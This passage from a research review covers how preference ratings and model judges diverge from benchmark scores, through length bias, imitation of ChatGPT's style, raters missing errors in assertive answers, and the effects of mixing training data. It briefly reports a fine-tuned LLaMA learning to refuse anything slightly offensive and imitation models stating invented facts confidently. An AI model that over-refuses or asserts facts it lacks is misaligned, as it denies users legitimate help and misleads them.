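| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
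| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

Adding one sentence could change GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points but its controlled win rate by only 10. Claude 2.1's controlled win rate still varied by 12 points, compared with 15 for its raw win rate.

The correction also brought the leaderboard closer to Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, it means that the model judge gave length more weight than Arena voters did, though the voters may still have considered length.

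### Concise and detailed answers judged by people

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) varied answer length more directly in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. GPT-4 Turbo answered the 805 AlpacaEval prompts under different instructions, then compared each new answer with its original one.

When the researchers pasted the same answer three times in a row, the tripled answer lost to a single copy more often than it won. Answers that GPT-4 Turbo had padded with broad, unrelated details did much worse than the originals. The result for tripled answers fits the Tülu study's count of unique tokens, since repeating an answer adds none.

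Additional length did help, up to about 800 words, when the model was instructed to use it to answer the question. The original answers averaged 364 words. The win rate was 20.7% for answers of up to 200 words, 62.6% for 400 to 600 words, 71.2% for 600 to 800 words, and 67.0% for 800 to 1,000 words.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 25 technology professionals and researchers to compare the answers. "Quality enhancement" in the table below is an instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical.

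| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, people | Win rate, model judge | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

People picked the concise answers even less often than the model judge did. Length control raised the concise score to 24 points above the human figure and lowered the score for quality enhancement to 17 points below it. The team repeated the test with answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. In all nine comparisons, the raw win rate was closer to people's choices than the length-controlled one.

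These results favour the explanation that longer answers win because they contain more of what the reader wants, at least for strong models. However, the raters all had expertise in language models and may have valued thoroughness more than most users do.

The results also seem to conflict with the better match to Chatbot Arena. Both can be true, partly because rank correlation measures only the order of the models. A formula can put 38 models in nearly the right order and still give an inaccurate win rate for unusually short answers. Length differences between models also partly reflect how developers trained them, while Hu and colleagues changed the length of one model's answers by asking for more or less content.

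### Whether the correction removes quality

Hu and colleagues object that length strongly affects human preference, so removing its effect afterwards is unreliable. A recipe might be short because it leaves out the oven temperature. If the regression attributes the recipe's loss to its length, the correction raises its score even though it lacks information the cook needs.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare responses as if they had the same length. They argue that a leaderboard should not depend heavily on whether a developer asked the model to be verbose. Someone who wants a longer answer can also ask for one. The controlled score is therefore often more useful for choosing a model to build on, but Hu and colleagues' results favour the raw score for predicting which of two existing answers a reader will prefer.

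Comparing answers of similar length avoids some of the problem. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five reference answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and compared every tested answer with the reference in its own band. Against these references, people preferred the concise answers 29.6% of the time instead of 10.8%, so much of their dislike of the concise answers depended on seeing a longer alternative. The judge's win rate for the concise answers was 28.4%, and its win rates were within 1.2 percentage points of people's in all nine comparisons. One weakness of this method is that forcing a reference answer into a word limit can make it better or worse.

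### Training on the longest responses

The same question arises when researchers choose training data by length. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on only the 1,000 longest of Alpaca's 52,000 responses. They compared this model with models trained on all of Alpaca, on 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rated highly, or on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had carefully selected or written.

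GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest responses over the LIMA model in 46.3% of comparisons and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%. The rest were ties. Human raters preferred the same longest-response model over the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 judgments. The researchers had told the raters to disregard length, but the raters may not have done so.

Zhao and colleagues checked in several ways whether length itself explained the preference. The comparison with LIMA helps answer this because the two models' responses were similar in length. LIMA's training responses were also more than twice as long as those in the winning set, so training on longer text was not enough to win. On Llama 2 13B, however, the LIMA model did better.

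In another check, the other two Alpaca-trained models were prevented from ending a response before 150 tokens. They still lost, but a model that has to continue after finishing its answer will probably write filler, so this mainly confirms that padding doesn't help. A fairer test used Mistral 7B and adjusted answer length through the prompt. GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on the longest responses, even though its answers averaged 184 tokens against 197 for the model trained on all of Alpaca.

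The researchers also had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the 1,000 longest responses to improve their structure and detail. Training on the rewritten set raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 3.2% to 6.0%, although the model's responses became slightly shorter. Zhao and colleagues called their combined evidence against length bias conclusive. That evidence rules out length as the only cause, but GPT-4 could still have somewhat favored longer responses when the lengths differed.

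On benchmarks for knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, untuned Llama 2 7B averaged 53.1. Training on the 1,000 longest responses raised the average by about one point, while training on LIMA raised it to 55.9. GPT-4 therefore preferred the model with the lower benchmark score, a smaller case of the 2023 divergence. Training on the rewritten set removed this conflict. Across three base models, it won 59.9% of comparisons with LIMA and lost 20.2%. It also raised the benchmark average to 56.4, so long responses do not have to mean lower benchmark scores.

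### Length preference in newer judges

The judges in these experiments were mostly versions of GPT-4 from 2023, and later models differ widely. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. He assumed that an unbiased judge would declare a tie, and measured bias as the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

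| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter answers by six pairs out of 50, a difference that could be due to chance. Soumik also cut off the end of some answers and paired them with the complete versions. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those with no preference for expanded answers noticed when something was missing.

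A larger comparison found almost no effect. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges tested on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. It warns against applying the result to other tasks or grading instructions. The two findings are compatible if length influences judges mainly when the answers are otherwise nearly equal in quality.

Some automatic raters are now biased toward concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which are trained to score responses, on correct and incorrect solutions to GSM problems. Four were more accurate when the correct solution was concise. One of these, from AllenAI, picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. The fifth, built on an older language model called DeBERTa, was more accurate when the correct solution was verbose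 (83.7%) than when it was concise (49.5%).

These tests measure judges and reward models, not readers. Soumik's expected tie, for instance, rests on the assumption that expanding an answer doesn't change its value, but some people might find the longer explanations easier to follow.

### The corrected size of the 2023 gap

None of the win rates in the Tülu study are corrected for answer length, including the 3.2% for FLAN V2 and the 70.5% for ShareGPT. Dubois and colleagues list corrected scores for the top fifteen and bottom five models on their leaderboard, but none of these models was trained only on FLAN. The two papers therefore don't show how large the gap would be after correction.

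Their scores show that the correction can change the order of other models from 2023. Without length control, Alpaca 7B won 2.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, slightly less than the 2.9% for Guanaco 7B, which Dettmers and colleagues trained on Open Assistant. With length control, Alpaca 7B rose to 5.9% and Guanaco 7B stayed at 2.9%.

Closing the gap between FLAN V2 and ShareGPT would take a much larger correction than the largest one among the paper's ordinary responses, which multiplied a model's odds of winning by about 2.7. Applying a correction of that size in FLAN V2's favour and another against ShareGPT would raise FLAN V2's win rate from 3.2% to about 8% and lower ShareGPT's from 70.5% to about 47%, shrinking the gap from 67 points to 39. This is only an illustration, because the judge and the baseline had changed since the Tülu study.

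Even a published length-controlled score for FLAN V2 would be hard to interpret. If the model's responses were much shorter than the baseline's on nearly every prompt, tanh(d ÷ s) would stay close to −1, and the regression could barely separate the effect of length from a general weakness of the model. Dubois and colleagues also limit φ to prevent anyone from raising a score by truncating a model's bad answers, which would lead the regression to attribute most of the losses to the model. A more direct test would be to prompt the FLAN V2 and ShareGPT models for answers of the same length, check that the lengths match, and have people compare the results.

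## Style, factual accuracy and the imitation of ChatGPT

An imitation model is a weaker model fine-tuned on the responses of a stronger proprietary one. The ShareGPT model in the Tülu study, which won 70.5% of its comparisons with Davinci-003, was largely an imitation of ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such models copy ChatGPT's style without acquiring its knowledge, and that human raters often fail to notice.

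### The False Promise experiments

The team fine-tuned three base models (GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, was meant for imitating ChatGPT on all kinds of requests. It contained about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a published collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

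A smaller dataset, NQ-Synthetic, was meant for imitating ChatGPT only on the factual questions of the Natural Questions benchmark, such as what the bird in *The Lion King* is called (Zazu). The researchers took ten of these questions with their answers, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and had it write 6,000 similar pairs with answers of a few words.

For the human ratings, 71 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the imitation models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They could choose either response or a tie. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The team had removed prompts that closely resembled the training data. It had also removed coding and non-English prompts because it did not expect crowd workers to review them reliably.

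The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure combines wins and ties. If 40% of the comparisons were ties, each model won 30%, and if more were ties, ChatGPT won more often than the imitation model. Ratings rose with the size of the base model but soon levelled off with more training data. The trends were the same when GPT-4 was the judge, though it preferred ChatGPT slightly more than the workers did.

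On Natural Questions, where an answer had to match the reference exactly, the broad dataset lowered scores and the targeted one raised them:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| NQ-Synthetic | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on ShareGPT-Mix, regardless of the amount of data, also failed to improve scores on HumanEval or on MMLU with five worked examples. Using a larger base model did improve the scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should build better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's output.

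Their explanation for the high ratings can be set out as an argument:

- Raters reward confident, well-organized responses and often miss factual errors in them.
- Training on ChatGPT's responses gives a model this style.
- The training does not give the model ChatGPT's knowledge or skill.
- Ratings therefore overstate how close the model has come to ChatGPT.

### How closely the models copied ChatGPT's style

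The evidence that imitation transfers style is strong. Gudibande and colleagues compared the imitation models' responses with ChatGPT's responses to the same prompts. Because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, they also compared its responses with a second set of ChatGPT responses, which gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect from an imitation model.

| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
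|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's response | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

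The models had picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone by 20 million tokens, and by 150 million they used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. Word overlap measures style less clearly, because responses that give the same facts also share words.

However, the ratings stayed roughly flat between 20 million and 150 million tokens, even as the models copied the layout more closely and their use of lists rose from 50% to 81%. If style explains the high ratings, most of its effect must have come from features the models learned early, such as tone or staying on the subject.

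One example shows how a model can copy the form of an answer without its content. The prompt asked how actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method, improves on an older one called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT correctly explained that actor-critic adds a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect. The imitation model claimed that standard REINFORCE has a separate critic for every action, although REINFORCE has no critic. A reader unfamiliar with the subject would have little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer, since both were tidy and confident.

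### Confident answers and missed errors

The False Promise study inferred that crowd workers had missed errors because their ratings were high while benchmark scores were low. It did not have experts fact-check all the responses that the workers rated. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this inference more directly by changing the tone of responses and counting the errors that workers found.

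In their first experiment, one group of workers rated the overall quality of 900 responses from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten types of error. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and errors in repeating information from the prompt lowered it much less. The raters may have cared little about accuracy, or they may not have noticed these errors, which other workers had marked.

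For the second experiment, the team added hidden instructions to the prompts, such as to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Workers again marked errors, this time in 1,500 responses from five models. The paper's authors checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table below shows the percentage of responses marked as containing a factual error, without those that refused the request:

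| Instruction on tone | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The workers found errors at more than half the authors' rate in cautious responses, about a fifth of the authors' rate when there was no instruction, and less than a tenth in assertive responses. The assertive responses looked the most accurate to the workers, although the authors found the most errors in them.

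The authors' estimates are imprecise because they had only about 60 responses for each of the five versions of the prompt, or 300 in total. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. The authors also knew their own hypothesis when they made the estimates. The workers' instructions told them to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair.

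Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and its quality score. This does not show that an assertive tone causes high ratings, because good responses may also sound more assertive. The instruction to be cautious produced the lowest quality ratings, but it also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and users have good reason to dislike refusals.

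These results support the claim that crowd workers miss errors in confident answers. GPT-4 judged 98% of both ChatGPT's and the imitation models' responses to be authoritative, so tone gave neither side an advantage. But an authoritative tone could still have affected the False Promise ratings by hiding the imitation models' errors. If workers noticed few errors in either set of responses, ChatGPT's greater accuracy would have earned it few extra votes.

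### Model judges and factual errors

A model judge might catch errors that a hurried person misses. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that judges often gave errors little weight. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 prompts on which a judge compares each model with an early version of GPT-4. The researchers changed the instructions so that the judge also scored five separate criteria, and then calculated how closely each criterion followed the overall score across models. These are the average Pearson correlations for four judges:

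| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The team concluded that the judges gave style the most weight. But a correlation of 0.999 is so high that the judges may not have separated style from overall quality at all. A judge could have decided which response was better first, then given it the higher style score.

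Feuer and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they altered the responses of the highest-scoring model. Changing one important fact in every response lowered the model's score by 13%. Having GPT-4o mini shorten the responses as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. These changes differed in extent, since sarcasm affected every sentence and the error only one. But a 13% loss seems small for a mistake in every response, because one wrong fact can make a response useless, for example by reversing which of two medicines is safe for children.

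The same paper introduces SOS-Bench, which combines 152,380 test items from 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. It shows a later case of the divergence in models trained on two instruction datasets, Tulu-SFT-Mix and Magpie. The table also includes results for each model after direct preference optimization (DPO), a further round of training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

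| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu-SFT-Mix + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Before DPO, the Tulu-SFT-Mix model led on all three groups of benchmarks, but the Magpie model's score from the judge was more than four times as high. DPO then more than doubled both models' scores from the judge while slightly lowering their world knowledge. The judge's scores did not track knowledge here. They may still have reflected something useful that the 19 benchmarks do not measure, such as how thoroughly the models explained things.

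Judges may miss errors because they give them little weight or because they cannot detect them. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested detection by removing most differences in style. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect, on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge got credit only if it favoured the correct response across both orders of presentation.

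| Judge | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompt that asks for its own answer first | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| o1-preview | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |

All but the first row used the longer prompt. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's results as little better than random guessing, but that assumes a judge that guesses once and keeps its choice when the order of the answers changes. A judge that guessed again for each order would be right in both only 25% of the time, so GPT-4o was probably detecting some errors. The pairs were also unusually hard for GPT-4o, because the team had selected questions it answered inconsistently.

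The last three models in the table write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they did much better than GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini date from early 2025, so current judges may do better than the best result here. In Soumik's 2026 tests, five judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, but this is a different ability, since a judge can notice a missing ending without knowing whether the rest is true.

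Tan and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy when it answered the questions itself (56.6% and 54.6% for GPT-4o). A judge that cannot answer a question has little to check a response against. Even a judge that can solve the problem may accept a mistake in the response it is grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 worked through mathematics problems, it often repeated errors from the responses it was grading. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference, its failure rate fell from 70% to 15%.

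The 2023 GPT-4 judge therefore did not independently confirm the crowd workers' ratings in the False Promise study, because both the judge and the workers could have missed the same confidently stated errors.

### Whether ShareGPT data improved ability

The most disputed part of the argument is the claim that imitation does not transfer knowledge or skill. Wang and colleagues responded to this claim in the Tülu paper. They agreed that open models trained on the available datasets were still well behind the best proprietary ones. But because results differed so much between datasets, they expected large gains from imitation data that covered a wide enough range of skills.

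Their ShareGPT model improved on several tests. Much of the apparent conflict with the False Promise study disappears once the same kinds of test are set side by side. These are the changes from the base model for LLaMA 13B:

| Test | Wang and colleagues, ShareGPT | Gudibande and colleagues, ShareGPT-Mix |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 46.4 to 47.7 | no gain |
| Factual questions without a passage | 11.5 to 7.1 (TyDiQA) | 20 to 15 (Natural Questions) |
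| HumanEval, one attempt | 16.2 to 16.1 | no gain |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 28.6 to 34.1 | – |
| GSM, with chain of thought | 14.5 to 27.0 | – |

Both teams found that training on ChatGPT's conversations lowered scores for recalling facts and made little difference to MMLU when the prompt included examples. Wang and colleagues report a larger MMLU gain in their main comparison because they tested without examples there. The code results agree if Gudibande and colleagues scored a single attempt per problem. The clearest improvement was in arithmetic with written reasoning, which Gudibande and colleagues did not test.

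At 65 billion parameters, a size the False Promise study did not include, ShareGPT data also raised the HumanEval score on single attempts, from 23.5 to 30.8. GSM rose from 50.0 to 59.0 while closed-book TyDiQA fell from 18.1 to 9.8, so the contrast between problem solving and factual recall was at least as strong in the larger model.

The drop in factual recall may not reflect a loss of knowledge, because TyDiQA's F1 score and exact matching on Natural Questions both penalize full sentences, such as "The bird in *The Lion King* is called Zazu" when the reference answer is "Zazu".

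The improvement from NQ-Synthetic raises the same doubt. Its 6,000 pairs could have covered only a small part of the test's content, yet training on them raised LLaMA 13B's score from 20 to 27. The base model probably knew many of these answers already and learned to give them in the expected form. Gudibande and colleagues see fine-tuning mainly as a way to get a model to use knowledge it acquired in pretraining. If so, the success of NQ-Synthetic is weak evidence that the model gained knowledge from ChatGPT, and the failure of ShareGPT-Mix is weak evidence that it lost any.

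As with TyDiQA, rescoring the responses by whether they contain the right answer would largely settle this. ChatGPT's responses need rescoring too, because it also tends to answer in sentences, so its score of 31 may be too low. The gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT could therefore be larger than these figures show.

Comparing two datasets in the Tülu study helps separate the effect of the stronger model from that of the prompts. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca contain the same prompts, but Davinci-003 wrote the responses in Alpaca and GPT-4 wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca.

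| Test | LLaMA 13B | Alpaca | GPT4-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no examples | 42.3 | 45.0 | 46.9 |
| GSM, with chain of thought | 14.5 | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 28.6 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| TyDiQA, no passage | 11.5 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| Win rate | – | 21.9 | 63.1 |

Replacing Davinci-003's responses with GPT-4's nearly tripled the win rate. It also added about 7 points on both GSM and HumanEval, although on GSM most of that gain only offset the harm Alpaca had done. Factual recall did not improve. GPT-4's responses are more than twice as long, which probably accounts for part of the higher win rate. Even so, the source of the responses had some effect on skill and a much larger effect on preference.

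### Small and large subsets of ShareGPT

If chat data affected only style, training a model on more of it should eventually stop improving its score on any test. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested this by training LLaMA on different amounts of ShareGPT data. The models took MMLU with five examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 graded their responses from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions.

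| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | – | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| 7B, selected ShareGPT conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| 7B, larger ShareGPT subset | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| 7B, all of ShareGPT | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA 13B | – | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| 13B, all of ShareGPT | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |

Training on about 3,000 selected conversations raised the 7B model's MT-Bench score by 3.21 points, and using the whole dataset added only another 0.05. On MMLU, the small subset added 2.1 points and the rest of the data another 9.8. GPT-4's grades thus barely reflected the MMLU gain from the additional data. The small subset may have done well on MT-Bench because its conversations were chosen for quality, but the models trained on the two larger sets also differ by 3 points on MMLU and by almost nothing on MT-Bench.

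A small amount of imitation data was enough to score well with the judge, as the False Promise argument predicts. But more data produced a substantial benchmark gain, a result that the False Promise study did not find and that weakens another part of its argument.

At 7B, full ShareGPT data raised the MMLU score by 11.9 points in the MT-Bench study and 5.7 in the Tülu study, while the False Promise study found no gain. The type of test cannot explain that difference, because all three studies ran MMLU with five examples. Differences in training are a more likely cause. The False Promise study went through its data once and reports a learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, of 0.002. The Tülu study went through its data twice at 0.00002, a hundred times lower. A rate as high as 0.002 can damage what a model learned in pretraining, which would hide any gain from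 the data. Retraining with the same conversations and settings would show whether this happened.

The MMLU gain may come from the model getting better at multiple-choice questions, as with templated data, rather than from learning new facts. ShareGPT conversations are much less like an exam than FLAN V2 is, but they include people asking ChatGPT for help with many kinds of tasks, and the larger sets would contain more such questions.

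### How much the ratings overstated

Whether ratings overstate ability depends partly on the prompts. False Promise removed coding prompts for good reason, but this also removed a task on which ChatGPT was far ahead. In the Tülu study, ChatGPT solved 72.2% of HumanEval problems on a single attempt, compared with 16.1% for the ShareGPT model at 13B. Two models can still write equally good emails despite such a gap, and a judgment that they do is an overestimate only if someone reads it as a claim about general ability.

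MT-Bench shows how much the subject can matter. The paper gives average win rates against other models for the imitation model Vicuna 13B and for GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT:

| Category | Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 47.5 | 53.8 |
| Science and engineering | 47.0 | 52.8 |
| Writing | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 32.6 |
| Coding | 36.9 | 55.0 |
| Mathematics | 18.0 | 63.8 |

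Vicuna was 6 points behind in the humanities and 46 behind in mathematics. Preference judgments can therefore show a large gap in skill if the prompts require that skill and the judge can tell when a response fails. Failures are easier to recognize in mathematics because its questions usually have a definite answer. A judge can more easily miss a few wrong dates in a fluent humanities essay, so the small gap there could mean that the models were similarly skilled or that the judge missed errors.

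The False Promise ratings have the same ambiguity. Some of the 255 prompts probably needed little specialist knowledge, and the imitation model may have been nearly as good as ChatGPT on those. On others, such as the question about reinforcement learning, a rating of "equal" would have been a mistake. Gudibande and colleagues released the ratings, so experts could check the facts in each pair of responses and count how often workers preferred a response with serious errors or rated it equal to the other. Unlike a comparison with Natural Questions, this would measure the overestimate directly.

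### What "imitation" transfers

A model trained on another model's responses can still behave differently from it. On ToxiGen, a test that tries to elicit hateful text, LLaMA 13B produced toxic output 82.6% of the time and ChatGPT 27.7%. After training on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, LLaMA's rate fell to 2.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that LLaMA had learned to refuse anything that looked even slightly offensive, while ChatGPT weighed refusal against being helpful.

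Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers can also teach a model to make up facts. Suppose ChatGPT can correctly name the designer of an obscure bridge and the base model cannot. Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answer rewards the base model for producing a name it has no basis for. After many such examples, it may supply a plausible name whenever someone asks who designed a bridge. Gudibande and colleagues warn of this effect and suggest that it may be better not to train a model on answers that contain information the model lacks.

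Worked solutions carry over to new problems more easily than isolated facts do. A model that learns to write out the steps of an arithmetic problem can use them on problems with different numbers, while the name of a bridge's designer helps only with questions about that bridge. This would explain why training on ShareGPT raised LLaMA's scores on GSM while its closed-book scores fell. It also limits the conclusion of the False Promise study, which tested only supervised training on collected ChatGPT conversations. As Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge, choosing the examples more carefully, or using ChatGPT to provide feedback during reinforcement learning, might transfer more.

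## Whether mixed training data removes the divergence

If benchmark scores and preference ratings measure separate abilities, a model trained on both templated and chat data should do well on both measures. It could learn to solve arithmetic problems from the templated data and to explain things well from the chat data. But if the two kinds of data train opposite habits, mixing them should lower the model's benchmark scores, its preference ratings, or both. For example, a model asked when the Suez Canal opened can't reply with just "1869" and also with a paragraph about the canal.

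The trade-off could still be small if the model learned to give short answers to questions about a supplied passage and long answers to open-ended requests.

### The two Tülu mixtures

Wang, Ivison and colleagues built the full Tülu mixture by adding ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca to the human-written one (FLAN V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant). These are the results for LLaMA 13B, with averages calculated from the published scores:

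| Training data | MMLU | GSM | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval | Average of five | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT alone | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 70.5 |
| Human-written mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 40.1 | 35.0 |
| Full mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 56.5 |

On each of the five benchmarks, the model trained on the full mixture either beat the best model trained on just one of the seven component datasets or came within 2.2 points of it. Its win rate, however, was 14 points below that of the model trained on ShareGPT alone, and also below those of the models trained on GPT4-Alpaca and Open Assistant.

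The researchers joined the datasets together, so the model trained on the full mixture saw every ShareGPT conversation as often as the ShareGPT model did. A shortage of chat data therefore cannot explain the lower win rate. Something in the added data must have changed how the model responded, though not necessarily the templated part, since Dolly and Code-Alpaca also produced low win rates on their own.

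Both models won more comparisons than an average of the individual datasets' win rates, weighted by number of examples, would predict. The model trained on the full mixture won 56.5%, compared with a predicted 38%, and the one trained on the human-written mixture won 35.0%, compared with a predicted 13%. Both seem to have learned, to some extent, which requests call for a chat-style response.

One reason may be that long responses dominate the training, since only response tokens count towards the training loss. FLAN V2 and CoT supply 41% of the examples in the full mixture but at most a tenth of the response tokens. In the human-written mixture, they supply 80% of the examples and about half of the tokens. The drop in win rate was also larger for that mixture, which scored 23 points below Open Assistant alone.

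Adding templated data to chat data still lowered the win rate in the larger 65B model, from 73.6 with ShareGPT alone to 61.8 with the full mixture. It raised the benchmark average from 52.8 to 55.7, but only because of TyDiQA, the test whose score depends most on answer length. Without TyDiQA, the average fell from 58.1 to 55.5.

Mixing also lowered a score that is not a preference rating. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the 13B model trained on ShareGPT gave truthful and informative answers to 60.0% of questions, compared with 41.6% for the model trained on the full mixture. This suggests that the loss does not only reflect GPT-4's preferences, although TruthfulQA is also scored by model judges.

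### Adding one kind of data at a time

The full Tülu mixture differs from ShareGPT in six datasets at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) better isolated the effect of templated data in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They took 20,000 examples each from Alpaca, CodeAlpaca and P3 (the templated collection behind T0) and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on every combination of the three.

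The researchers averaged accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and ran HumanEval separately. For comparison, GPT-4 rated responses to 1,180 prompts on eight skills, such as factuality, completeness and conciseness. The researchers converted these ratings, which are absolute scores rather than win rates, to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Benchmarks, 7B | Benchmarks, 13B | HumanEval, 7B | HumanEval, 13B | GPT-4 rating, 7B | GPT-4 rating, 13B |
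|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 58.8 | 21.3 | 26.2 | – | – |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 61.0 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | 56.2 | 60.7 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 57.4 | 62.4 |
| P3 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca + CodeAlpaca | 56.1 | 59.5 | 25.0 | 27.4 | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| Alpaca + P3 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| CodeAlpaca + P3 | 57.9 | 61.9 | 20.1 | 25.0 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
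| All three | 57.1 | 61.0 | 23.8 | 32.9 | 59.6 | 61.4 |

The HumanEval figures allow ten attempts per problem.

Adding P3, a templated dataset, to the training data lowered the rating GPT-4 gave in all six comparisons, by between 1.6 and 4.2 points, while adding CodeAlpaca, a code dataset, raised it in all six. Training on data other than general chat therefore does not in itself lower the rating, and templated data must have some property that code data lack.

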